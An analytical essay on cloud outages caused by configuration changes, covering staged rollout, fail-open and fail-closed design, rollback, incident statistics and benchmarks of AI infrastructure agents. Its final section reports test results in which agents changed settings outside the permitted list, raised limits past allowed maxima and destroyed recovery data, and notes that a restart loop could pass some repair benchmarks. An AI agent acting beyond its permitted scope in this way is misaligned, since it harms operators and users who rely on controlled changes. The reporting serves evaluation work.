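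An even simpler way to find the fault would have been to send the request once, without deleting anything, and count the results. Only a few customers had asked for a removal, so a list of more than 4,000 prefixes would have looked suspicious even to someone who could not read the code. This number was available to the job before its first deletion, and an agent doing the same work could have stopped to ask about it.

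Amazon's evidence is mixed on whether operators could have seen the dependency. The DynamoDB team could read both the single check and the deletion by age in the Enactor's code. The team had also considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, which was harmless as long as another update followed. Nobody had recorded that an Enactor could fall so far behind that its plan was old enough to delete. According to Howard in Kazuya's transcript, a test might run a million times without producing the sequence that triggers the failure.

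A model checker can search for such a sequence before it happens. The user describes a system as a set of steps and gives a rule, such as that no process may delete the plan in use, and the checker tries the possible orders of the steps. Younas's checker stored 23,201 states and found an order that broke a rule of this kind. But he wrote the model after Amazon had explained the outage, so he knew what to include. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, started from a translation by ChatGPT that treated all of an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once he divided the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

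Amazon had no such model before the outage. When its engineers built one afterwards, they found that the original design was correct and that small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race. A model from the design stage would have missed the race unless someone had kept comparing the model with the code. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, compared the new model with the code for the engineers and found the differences that mattered, along with some that were only simplifications in the model. Q was less successful with the logs. It first picked out a failure that happened more than a minute after the record disappeared, but that failure was an effect of the outage.

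An agent doing the clean-up on October 19 could have checked which plan the regional endpoint was using before it deleted plan 110. But if it had checked just before A's update, it would have found plan 145 in use, and the deletion would have seemed safe.

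## What staged rollout, limits and rollback catch and miss

Staged rollout, limits and rollback can reduce the damage from a dependency that operators did not foresee. But companies were already using some of these safeguards when these outages happened, so it matters what each one needs to work.

### How many machines a canary needs

A staged rollout works only if the fault shows on the first machines, a check notices it, and the rollout stops before the next stage. Suppose each machine with a faulty change has a probability *p* of showing the fault during the waiting period, and the machines fail independently. One machine shows nothing with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* machines all show nothing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The canary therefore reveals the fault with probability

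1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each machine independently has a 0.001 chance of showing the fault, the chance of seeing it on at least one of 1,000 machines is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. That leaves a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company would need to put the change on about 3,000 machines to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the fault.

| Canary machines | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
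| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% | 0% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0% |

These figures are optimistic because they include cases where only one machine shows the fault. Among a thousand machines, a few may crash for other reasons, so a health check has to tolerate some failures. If it stops the rollout only after three failures, the chance of catching a fault with *p* = 0.001 on a thousand machines drops from 63 per cent to about 8 per cent.

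Missing such a fault is often tolerable, though. If *p* is 0.001 on every machine, the fault will hit about 1,000 machines in a fleet of a million during the same period, and the others can usually take over their work. Faults that take down a whole service mostly have a *p* close to 1. With *p* = 0.9, testing on five machines will reveal the fault 99.999 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike's channel file, Google's policy with blank fields and Cloudflare's oversized feature file probably all caused faults of this kind. A handful of machines would have revealed each fault if they had received the new data first and done normal work with it.

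The first stage should also be small because some damage is hard to undo. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, people would still have had to repair up to 85,000 by hand. Installing the update on a hundred of the company's own computers would have revealed the same fault. Larger stages are useful later, to find rarer faults.

### Faults that pass at any canary size

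The calculation assumes that *p* is the same on the canary as on the rest of the fleet. When a harmful change got through a staged rollout, *p* was usually at or near zero on the first machines and much higher later.

Dormant code is the simplest case. Code that doesn't run cannot fail, so *p* = 0, and the last column of the table applies no matter how many machines the company uses. Google's quota checks and Fastly's bug both passed this way. The Cloudflare job that deleted customers' prefixes in February 2026 probably did too. Engineers merged the code on February 5, according to Tuber and Trumic, but the job first ran ten minutes after its release had finished on February 20. Any check on the job's effects during the release would have passed, because the job had not run yet. To test dormant code, someone has to make the canary run it, either by sending the canary suitable data or by switching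 the new feature on in stages.

A canary group can also lack the kind of machine on which the fault appears. The defect behind the Exchange outage was worse on servers with more processor cores. Suppose 5 per cent of a fleet has the newest hardware and an engineer picks 20 canary machines at random. The chance that none of them has it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Choosing one machine of each type avoids this problem without adding canary machines, as long as the engineer knows which differences matter.

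A staged rollout does not easily reproduce the load of an emergency, because while it is going well the other servers are healthy and the canary carries only its ordinary share of traffic. No stage of the July rollout happened to combine Teams traffic, missing servers and a North American peak, so the rollout did not expose the Exchange defect. Engineers can imitate this load by sending the canary as much traffic as it would have to carry in an emergency. This puts some real users at risk, but only those on a few machines.

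The other common reason a staged rollout misses a fault is that the wait between stages is too short. Watching more machines can make up for a short wait only if the fault strikes at random. If each machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any given hour, watching 1,000 machines for one hour or 100 machines for ten hours gives a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Azure Front Door's servers crashed about five minutes after they received the faulty metadata, so a canary of any size would have looked healthy after one minute.

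Finally, the harm may appear in a system that nobody is checking. When Cloudflare changed its database permissions in stages in November 2025, the database stayed healthy and the proxy failed. In its plan after the outage, Cloudflare distinguished three ways a fault can spread: between data centres, between groups of customers, and between services. Staged rollouts usually address the first two. Operators could look for the third by checking every service that uses the changed one, but a hidden dependency is by definition missing from their list of those services. A cruder measure, such as the company-wide error rate, needs no list. That rate would have risen in November, but it would not have shown that the database change was the cause.

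### Limits, and what to do when a change exceeds one

Limits such as minimum-capacity checks, caps on deletions and limits on routes restrict how much a change can do, whatever the reason for the change. They miss harmful changes of ordinary size, such as the deletion of a single DNS plan at Amazon.

Slowing a change down isn't enough by itself. Tuber and Trumic credit the gradual pace of the February deletions with sparing three-quarters of the customers' prefixes. But the job had no automatic check between deletions, and at 22 a minute it would have removed all 4,306 prefixes in a little over three hours if an engineer hadn't stopped it. Cloudflare is working on a circuit breaker for changes that are too fast or too broad, and on directly monitoring whether customers' services behave correctly. A fault in those services could also stop a change, which might catch small but harmful changes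 that limits on speed and breadth would miss.

A limit also needs a safe response when something exceeds it. Cloudflare's proxy correctly rejected a file with more than 200 features, but the way it handled the rejection caused the outage. A program that cannot use its new settings has three main options: keep the old ones (which Cloudflare calls failing stale), let requests through unchecked (failing open), or refuse them (failing closed).

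| Behaviour | Effect on visitors | Cost for a security product |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old settings | Usually none | It misses attacks that only the new settings would stop |
| Fail open | They can use the site | It lets in attacks that it would normally stop |
| Fail closed | They cannot use the site | It shuts out attackers and everyone else |

Old settings are usually the best fallback if they exist. A bot detector works almost as well with a file from five minutes ago. Settings become less useful as they age, though, and because nobody outside notices anything, a machine could keep using old ones for weeks. An alert when settings reach a certain age would prevent this.

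When a service has no usable old settings, whether it should fail open or closed depends on how much harm an attack can do. Suppose a website receives a million requests while its bot check is broken, and 2 per cent come from bots. Failing closed turns away 980,000 legitimate requests, and failing open admits 20,000 from bots. Failing open does less harm unless one bot request does more than 49 times as much harm as losing one legitimate request. A bot request that copies prices probably does less harm than that, but one that can steal the customer database does far more. A login service should nearly always fail closed. Gergely reports in *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, expects some services to let customers choose. That makes sense, because Cloudflare cannot know how much an attack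 would harm each customer.

A program that appears to fail open can accidentally fail closed. In November 2025, Cloudflare's older proxy gave every request a bot score of zero, and some customers' rules blocked requests with that score. Cloudflare therefore plans to assign a "passable classification" when the bot module fails, so that customers' rules let the traffic through. Whoever chooses a default value has to know how other programs will use it, which is another dependency operators can overlook.

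None of these options helps a program that accepts bad settings and fails later, as CrowdStrike's sensor did.

### What rollback needs

Rollback is fast when engineers have prepared a way to restore the earlier state, such as a saved copy of the settings or a feature flag for the new code. Nobody then has to write, build or test anything during the outage. Fast rollback also depends on several other conditions, each of which failed in at least one outage.

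| What rollback needs | Outage in which it was missing |
|---|---|
| Engineers know which change to undo | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
| The saved settings are free of the fault | Azure Front Door, October 2025 |
| The usual tools still cover the change | Exchange Online, November 2026 |
| The change has not destroyed data | Cloudflare, February 2026 |
| The machine can start and receive the correction | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |

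The Exchange case is the least obvious, because Microsoft had rollback tools and its servers could still receive an update. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) quotes a statement posted on November 16 by Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, agents and platform. Lamanna wrote that the defect was several months old, so "our normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change". Flighting is Microsoft's word for releasing a feature to selected groups first.

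Lamanna does not explain why age made such a difference. One likely reason is that restoring July's version of the software would also have removed whatever Microsoft had added since, possibly including security fixes. Another is that engineers usually delete a feature flag once the new code seems safe, because every flag doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, too many to test. Hochstein describes a similar dilemma with clean-up in general, where deleting something that may still be in use is dangerous but leaving it is also risky. A company could keep flags longer for code that every request depends on, and accept the extra testing.

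Deleted data needs a different remedy. At the time of the February outage, Cloudflare was working on separate saved copies of settings, which would let engineers restore an earlier version for one customer or all of them almost instantly. Customers would be unable to change their addresses through the API during the restoration. That matters less than keeping their traffic flowing, except to a customer who needs to make an urgent change then.

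Hochstein considers it unavoidable that an outage can happen before a company finishes such work, because the company remains exposed to a known risk until the fix is in use.

### Cloudflare's Code Orange programme

Cloudflare's Code Orange plan describes in unusual detail a company trying to install all these safeguards at once. Cloudflare published the plan on December 19, 2025, two weeks after its second global outage in a month, and gave it priority over all other work. Its goals for the end of March 2026 were to put configuration changes through the same staged process as software, give every system a sensible way to fail, and make sure the right people could get into its tools in an emergency.

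In the existing process for software releases, the team that owns each service defines which measurements count as success or failure, how the release proceeds and how to undo it. The system then carries out the release and reverses it if a step fails. How well this works depends on the measurements, so a rule like the one from 2019 could pass every stage if the team measured blocked attacks but not processor time.

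Cloudflare announced on May 1, 2026 that the work was complete. Snapstone, its new system for releasing configuration in stages, works on packages that each team defines, such as a data file or a switch. This flexibility is useful, but it means someone first has to recognise a type of configuration as risky. Cloudflare writes that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly.

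Snapstone would probably have caught November's feature file, because the newer proxy failed as soon as it read the file. It is less certain that Snapstone would have caught December's setting, which harmed only customers who were on the older proxy and used managed firewall rules. The early stages would have had to include some of those customers' traffic to reveal the fault. Cloudflare's software releases start with its own employees and then move on to free customers. If few people in those two groups use a feature, *p* is close to zero for any fault in that feature until the change reaches paying customers.

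Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of its services for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' own programs, now has several copies, including one for free customers only, who receive each change first. In one week, Cloudflare released changes to Workers more than 50 times, often with several releases under way at once. Frequent small releases make each change easier to inspect, but overlapping releases can make it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

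For break-glass access, Cloudflare listed the tools that engineers need to see, debug and change its systems. The emergency routes had previously reached few of these tools, and only a handful of people could use them. More than 200 staff rehearsed the backup logins for 18 services in the April drill, so these are much more likely to work under pressure than the bypass that hardly anyone knew in 2019. Wider access also gives an attacker more accounts to target, so the company has to protect the emergency routes as carefully as the normal ones.

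The fourth part of the programme is the Codex, the coding rules that Cloudflare's AI reviewers enforce (unrelated to OpenAI's agent of that name). It is mandatory for all engineering and product teams. Cloudflare specialists propose and discuss a standard, then condense it into short rules of the form "If you need X, use Y". Code that seems to break a rule needs an additional review by a person.

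One rule bans `unwrap`, the method that stopped the proxy in November, outside tests and build scripts. Reviewers could certainly have found that call. But a programmer could have obeyed the rule by making the proxy return an error page instead of crashing, and visitors still would not have seen the website. The rule would have prevented the outage only if it had also led someone to ask what the proxy should do without a valid feature file.

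### Evidence that the programme works

The programme had a mixed record while it was under way. On January 22, 2026, an error in an automated routing policy made a router in Miami leak BGP prefixes, according to Cloudflare. The job that caused the February outage was also part of the programme. Tested automation is usually safer than a person typing commands, but each new safeguard is also new software with its own defects, and it needs a staged rollout as much as any other change.

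Since May, the public record shows many small incidents and no repeat of the global failures of late 2025. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026), which collects notices from Cloudflare's status page, lists between 78 and 101 incidents in each month from April to October. The monthly count shows no downward trend, but nearly all the recent incidents are minor. Pingoru began counting in April, so its figures can't be used to compare incidents before and after the programme began. Cloudflare also promised to inform customers faster and more often, which could raise the number of notices even as the service improves.

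Three incidents were larger. On July 1, network performance in North America was poor for about ten hours, according to IsDown's *Cloudflare is investigating issues with network performance in ENAM and WNAM, US* (2026). outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) records a partial outage in 20 locations, including Dallas and Sydney, on November 4. On November 26, according to outages.live, the dashboard and related APIs partly failed, while cached files and security features on the network kept working. The November 26 incident fits the programme's aim of keeping a fault in one service from spreading to others. None of these notices identifies a cause, so they don't show whether configuration changes were involved or whether Snapstone limited the damage.

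Seven months without a global outage is encouraging but weak evidence. Suppose such outages happened at random, twice a year on average, and the programme had changed nothing. The chance of none in seven months would still be

e^(−2 × 7/12) ≈ 0.31.

It would take about 18 quiet months to bring this down to 5 per cent. A count of faulty changes that Snapstone stopped early would be better evidence and would accumulate much faster, but Cloudflare's announcement doesn't contain one. Cloudflare bases its claim that the work would have prevented both outages on reasoning about the two faults. That reasoning is fairly convincing for those faults but gives little indication of whether the work would prevent an outage from the next one.

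### How much delay a security rule can bear

The main objection to staging is that late protection is less useful. Cloudflare made this argument about its firewall rules in 2019, and its December 2025 plan still described speed as a feature. CrowdStrike's unstaged releases of Rapid Response Content reflected the same priority.

By the end of 2025, Cloudflare had concluded that near-instant distribution is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *q* be the probability that a rule is faulty, *S* the loss that staging avoids when it is, *v* the value of the protection per hour and *t* the delay in hours. Staging is worthwhile if

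*q* × *S* > *v* × *t*.

Suppose one rule in 1,000 would cause a global outage that costs $50 million, and staging would cut that cost to $500,000. Staging then saves an expected $49,500 per rule (*q* × *S* = 0.001 × $49.5 million). A one-hour delay is worthwhile unless an hour of the rule's protection is worth more than that. An hour of protection is almost certainly worth less than that for a minor improvement to a rule against cross-site scripting, but it may well be worth more for a rule against an attack that is already spreading.

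However, urgency affects both sides of the comparison, because hurried rules are more often faulty. If one in 200 hurried rules would cause an outage, the same calculation gives $247,500.

The delay can also be shorter than an hour. Many of the worst faults have a *p* close to 1 and show within a few minutes. If a two-minute first stage catches them, then with the original figures it is worthwhile unless the rule's protection is worth more than about $1.5 million an hour. A few emergencies may exceed that. A short stage on a few machines is therefore sensible for nearly every rule, including urgent ones. It would miss slower faults, such as the one at Azure Front Door, so changes that can wait can go through longer stages.

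Gergely has a different objection, that staging adds friction to every deployment and takes a lot of work that nobody notices when it succeeds. Gergely argues that this is too much for a small company whose product changes daily. That is probably right for a system like Snapstone, but other forms of staging take less work. Gergely's own examples include Datadog, a monitoring company that lost $5 million in 2023 after its machines installed an operating system update within the same time window. Running on three cloud providers didn't help, because the update reached machines on all three together. Giving each provider a different day for updates would have taken little effort.

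Customer changes remain a problem even for a large company. Cloudflare noted in its December plan that a customer's new setting also reaches the whole network within seconds, and in its May announcement it promised staging only for internal changes. Valid customer settings triggered the outages at Fastly and Azure Front Door. A customer who blocks an attacker reasonably expects the block to work everywhere at once, and cannot know that the setting is the first to run faulty code.

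## What studies of many outages show

Companies write detailed post-mortems mostly about large outages, and many companies write few or none. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) looked for usable incident reports from nine cloud services. They dropped three because most of their reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs. They also dropped AWS because it had published only 17 reports, though these were thorough. In many reports from the remaining five, the company stated only that it had resolved the problem.

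Well-documented cases such as Facebook's 2021 outage can show how a configuration push does harm, but finding out how often this happens requires counting many incidents. Such counts are scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of about 1,800 research papers, includes only 11 empirical studies of failures.

### Configuration's share of outages

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, gathered 597 outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. For each service and month, they searched the web for outages and read the first 30 results. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage and tagged it with one or more of 13 causes. They found no cause for 355 of the outages.

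"Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?", a study of 597 outages, assigns 34 of its 340 cause tags (10 per cent) to configuration, compared with 16 per cent to upgrades and 15 per cent each to network failures and bugs. The tags cover only the 242 outages with a known cause, and some outages have several tags. Configuration played a part in 34 outages, which is 14 per cent of those with a known cause and less than 6 per cent of all 597.

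Configuration problems occurred together with bugs in 13 outages, with overload in 12 and with human error in 9. The researchers tagged only the causes their sources stated. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", they did not add a tag for a bug or a human error, although either could have produced the bad setting.

At Google, configuration pushes account for 31 per cent of outage triggers, about three times as large a share. But configuration isn't among the top root causes listed from Google's post-mortems. Software leads with 41 per cent, followed by failures in the development process with 20 per cent and complex system behaviour with 17 per cent. If a new setting activates an old bug, the trigger is recorded as a configuration push and the root cause presumably as software.

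Bunschoten's bachelor's thesis, *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (2025), examined 979 of Google's public incident reports, of which only 258 mentioned a root cause. Bunschoten classified 50 of these by hand and used a language model for the rest. Of the 258, 44 (17 per cent) were classified as configuration errors and 53 as code defects, while 56 were too vague to classify. The description of a code defect given to the model also covered rollouts, so the model may have counted some faulty configuration rollouts as code defects.

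*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports Uptime Institute surveys of data-centre operators. In early 2026, 41 per cent of the operators who answered about network outages named configuration or change management as one of the most common causes, as did 51 per cent of those who answered about outages of IT systems and software. Each operator could choose up to three causes, so these figures show how many operators often have the problem, not how many outages it causes.

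In the same analysis, the leading cause depends on which outages are counted. Power was the main cause of data centres' most recent serious outages, while network problems most often disrupted IT services. Damage to fibre-optic cables was the most common cause of outages that became public in 2025. The Uptime Institute rates the accuracy of public reports as "poor", so Gunawi's data may be inaccurate too.

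Repairs may also indicate how often configuration causes outages. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) reports that at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, changes that followed incidents were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to target server configuration. Configuration may have caused many of those incidents, but engineers may also change settings, such as limits and alerts, to prevent repeats whatever the original cause.

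### Failures between systems

Gunawi and colleagues have a category for outages that began in another service, and this category accounts for 8 per cent of their tags. For example, a failure of Amazon's disk storage brought down its virtual machines.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines a different kind of failure, in which two systems each work as specified but interpret something that passes between them differently. In a Google outage, a monitor that was no longer registered reported zero resource use for the company's user-identification system. A quota system treated the zero as the expected load and reduced the user-identification system's capacity, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

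The researchers found that 11 of 55 incidents at Google Cloud, Azure and AWS, or 20 per cent, were failures of this kind. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between about 12 and 32 per cent, even if the 55 incidents were typical.

Their definition leaves out many hidden dependencies, such as when a service fails because something it needs is down, as Lambda did during the S3 outage, or when systems compete for the same hardware. In the bookshop, Shipping's failure would probably count, because one program accepted a cache size that another could not read, but Checkout's would not, because it ran out of shared memory.

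*AutoARTS*, by Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, used a much broader definition of a dependency problem and found one in 37 per cent of 2,051 high-impact Azure incidents. The definition covers any trouble in a service that the affected one relies on, and some problems at the boundaries between teams. A team of two to four people read the reports and discussions for each incident and questioned the engineers when something was unclear. They found an average of 3.6 contributing factors per incident, and about half the incidents had four or more.

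Their main categories group configuration with other causes, so they don't show its share. The largest category that includes configuration, at 50 per cent, covers mistakes in code, configuration and written instructions. Another, at 20 per cent, covers problems in releasing code or configuration. The most common factor, at 61 per cent, was a gap in monitoring or testing that kept engineers from noticing a problem early.

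Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, also studied Azure, but only incidents that began with software bugs. There were 112 of these in six months of 2018, around 40 per cent of all severe incidents, according to a blog summary with the same title (2019). Incidents that began with configuration are therefore in the other 60 per cent, which the study did not examine. One of its categories, data-format bugs, overlaps with the failures that Tang and colleagues studied, so the study counts some failures between systems as ordinary software bugs.

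| Study | What the percentages count | Configuration | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunawi and colleagues | Cause tags from public reports | 10% | 8% |
| Google | Triggers of its own outages | 31% | No such category |
| Bunschoten | Public Google reports that mention a root cause | 17% | Only version conflicts |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Operators who named the cause | 41% (network), 51% (IT systems) | Not comparable |
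| Tang and colleagues | Incidents at three cloud providers | Not counted | 20% |
| Dogga and colleagues | Azure incidents, with several factors each | Mixed with code | 37% |

### One outage, several labels

The studies cover different companies and years, but their figures would differ even if all of them had examined the same outages. In the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, a policy with blank fields crashed a program that could not handle them, and the restarting copies then overloaded a database. The studies would probably have classified it like this:

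| Classification | Probable label |
|---|---|
| Google's triggers | Configuration push |
| Google's root causes | Software |
| Gunawi and colleagues | Configuration, bugs and load |
| Liu and colleagues | Software bug |
| Tang and colleagues | Not counted, if the missing check was a bug |
| Dogga and colleagues | Mistakes in code or configuration, deployment, load and perhaps monitoring |

A researcher who gives each outage only one label has to choose between the policy and the code, which raises the share of outages attributed to one and lowers the share attributed to the other.

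Figures for human error vary even more. It makes up 4 per cent of the tags in Gunawi's study, but 92 per cent of the operators in Uptime's survey called it at least a minor contributor to their serious outages. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter from a book on accident investigation, gives a typical rate of over 70 per cent for large complex systems. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, shows the same quiz question about data-centre outages twice in one set of slides, with answers of 85 and 70 per cent for human error. The variation mostly reflects differences in how people use the label.

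### The dispute over root causes

Safety researchers object to the idea of a single root cause, which is a deeper problem than inconsistent labels. Cook argues that an accident needs several faults at once, so calling one of them the root cause satisfies a social need for blame and does not reflect a technical understanding of the failure.

A public database of incidents reduces AWS's account of the 2017 S3 outage to one root cause, an engineer's command with incorrect parameters. That is accurate, but the entry omits that the tool lacked a minimum-capacity check and that nobody had fully restarted the index for years. AWS could address both of those problems, but it could not prevent every typing mistake.

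Dogga and colleagues describe a similar case at Azure. One customer sent a service 60 times the load it could handle, and an engineer labelled the incident a load problem. But the service also could not limit a customer's requests, and it did not release resources when requests failed. No alert warned of the early signs, and the team could not see its measurements because they were stored alongside the failing service. Repairing just one of these faults might have prevented the outage, and the easiest one to repair might not be the one named in the label.

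Microsoft engineers gave each incident one label, and in a sample of 1,241 post-mortems, 29 per cent of those labels were wrong. Dogga and colleagues therefore allowed several labels per incident. Because of the counts of these labels, Microsoft set up a team to build a shared tool for limiting requests. This answers Cook well, at least for a company with thousands of incidents, which needs to count them before it can decide what to repair first.

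Cook argues that people who insist in hindsight that operators should have noticed a system's flaws before an accident usually have a naive idea of how such systems work, because parts are constantly failing and being replaced. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) questions two assumptions of conventional accident analysis: that people can foresee harm, and that investigators can establish the one true story of an accident.

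These doubts apply more to some outages than to others. Probably nobody could have predicted the exact sequence that emptied DynamoDB's address record. CrowdStrike's mismatch was much easier to find, but someone still had to think of counting the fields and inputs, which seems obvious mainly because everyone now knows the numbers differed.

Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, notices what companies leave out of their outage reports. Cloudflare explained in detail how its clean-up job deleted customers' prefixes in February 2026, but said little about how engineers restored the most difficult ones. Hochstein wants to know whether the engineers already had tools for this or had to improvise, and calls this the most interesting part.

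He still reads these accounts closely and considers Cloudflare's the most detailed in the industry. Such accounts are the only public source for the order of events. No one could learn from a count of configuration outages that Facebook's name servers withdrew their own routes after the backbone failed. Short incident reports don't help much either. Tang and colleagues could tell from them that two systems had interacted badly, but learned little about exactly how the systems disagreed, so they turned to the bug records of open-source projects.

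Larger studies have the same selection problem because they usually depend on post-mortems too. Satarin's *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2023) summarises a 2022 study by Ghosh and colleagues of 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, all of which had complete post-mortems. Microsoft requires post-mortems only for severe incidents, so a configuration mistake that engineers caught early would rarely appear in such a study.

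### The changes that went well

Post-mortems and incident studies both start from failures, so they omit similar changes that did no harm. *Learning from Change* (2026) includes those changes too. It covers about 175,000 changes that one company made in a year. About 4,200 of them, or 2.4 per cent, triggered a serious incident. This count is probably incomplete, because it depends on staff having recorded which change caused each incident.

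A weak warning sign can look strong in a study that leaves out harmless changes. Suppose 80 per cent of harmful changes do something for the first time, but so do 30 per cent of harmless ones. At this company, 3,360 harmful changes and 51,240 harmless ones would show the sign. It would appear in four out of five post-mortems, yet only about 6 per cent of the changes that showed it would be harmful.

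Global outages are far rarer than serious incidents at one company. Cloudflare's firewall team handled 476 change requests in the 60 days before the outage of July 2019, a pace of about 2,900 a year. If each change independently has the same small chance of causing a global outage, the risk adds up as follows:

| Chance per change | Expected global outages per year | Chance of at least one in 60 days |
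|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.29 | 5% |

A process that works 99.9 per cent of the time would cause almost three global outages a year. Suppose none of the 476 changes caused a global outage and the faulty rule came next. A reviewer who approved all 477 without reading them would have been right 476 times and would have had little reason to doubt the method before the outage.

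At this pace, a team can keep such outages to one every ten years only if no more than about one change in 29,000 causes one. A run of 476 successes is far too short to show that a team has reached that standard, because there would be a 5 per cent chance of such a run even if one change in 159 caused a global outage. The team would need about 87,000 changes without a global outage, which would take 30 years, to rule out a rate worse than one in 29,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

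## How well AI agents foresee the effects of infrastructure changes

Researchers have mostly tested infrastructure agents on systems that are already broken, where the agent uses alerts, logs and measurements to find the cause and attempt a repair. Predicting harm before a change is a different task, because the system is still healthy, the change looks harmless and there are no symptoms to narrow the search. An agent repairing a fault can also try another fix if the first one fails, but an agent that mistakenly deletes a live DNS plan has already caused the harm it was supposed to predict.

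Tests of repair are still relevant to foresight, because every repair is itself a change that can break something else.

### Repairs to live systems

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 repair tasks in a chat service, an online shop and a business administration system. The applications ran on Kubernetes, which starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of machines. Simulated users kept sending requests to the applications, and each agent had an hour.

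An attempt passed only if the repair was safe and the service then worked normally for three minutes under continuing traffic. To count as safe, a repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, leave protected data intact and change only the settings the task permitted. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of the time.

The agent changed a setting outside the permitted list in 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts. At least 261 of these changes were in a different subsystem from the fault. Some may have been harmless, because the test counts a change whether or not it did damage.

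Agents were better at finding the repair than at judging when to stop. Half of them took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those attempts still failed. About half of these 672 failed only because the service had not recovered, for example because the fault had left duplicate records. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept adjusting settings. In 38 attempts, the agent corrected a service's limit on database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. A database accepts a limited number of connections, so a high limit for one service can leave others short, as the larger cache did in the bookshop.

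More reasoning hardly helped. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the combined pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest.

Real faults also overlap, and nobody tells the operator when one begins. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a live application for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrived, typically with six active at once. Some came from changes to code or configuration that had passed basic checks. For each fault, the scoring gave equal weight to linking it to the right alerts, locating it and repairing it. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults. The tests used cheap models, and each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do with more time.

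Tian and colleagues also ran each application with the same faults but no agent, which gives the most direct measure of harm in any of these tests. Depending on the agent, users experienced between 77 and 151 per cent as much trouble as they did without one. Four methods that lowered the figure with one model raised it by at least 24 per cent with another.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrator rights on 12 tasks. One task came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched the identity that its partners had on record. Some agents corrected the identity, which cut off a partner server. Another task was to recover data from a damaged database. Opening the database, even just to inspect it, can trigger a log cleanup that deletes the records needed for the recovery, and 13 of the 18 agent configurations made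 this mistake at least once.

Earlier benchmarks would have missed much of this damage. In AIOpsLab, according to Fu and colleagues, a repair passes if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench it passes if the alert clears. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a loop that only restarts programs can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without correcting the fault.

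Clark and colleagues scored agents' diagnosis and repair separately on 90 problems. The best diagnosis rate was 72.6 per cent and the best repair rate was 78.5 per cent. On metastable failures, no agent identified both interacting causes. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and model, by applying a standard remedy or trying again. STRATUS, the agent with the best repair rate, can undo a failed attempt before making another. A good repair score can therefore reflect repeated attempts, which are little help in judging a change before it is made.

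### Scores for risky changes

Some companies already use machine learning to predict which changes will cause incidents. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam and Henrysson, 2026) describes a model that replaced a risk questionnaire at the Royal Bank of Canada. The model uses change requests, past incidents and a graph of dependencies between applications. It detects high-risk changes at about 3.25 times the rate of the old process. Its AUC is 0.87, meaning it scores a randomly chosen risky change higher than a randomly chosen safe one 87 per cent of the time.

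*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar system for code changes at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5 per cent of changes have historically caused incidents. A language model extracts features from each change, and a separate model predicts the risk. It caught 78.8 per cent of the harmful changes in its test data, and 92.6 per cent of its warnings were correct. If the test data had the usual 5 per cent of harmful changes, 1,000 changes would work out like this:

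| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 39 | 3 | 42 |
| Cleared | 11 | 947 | 958 |

The share of harmful changes would fall from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent among those cleared. This is a large improvement, but the 11 harmful changes still cleared would now be recommended. Using the number of lines changed made the predictions worse, which is consistent with the outages, several of which began with a tiny edit.

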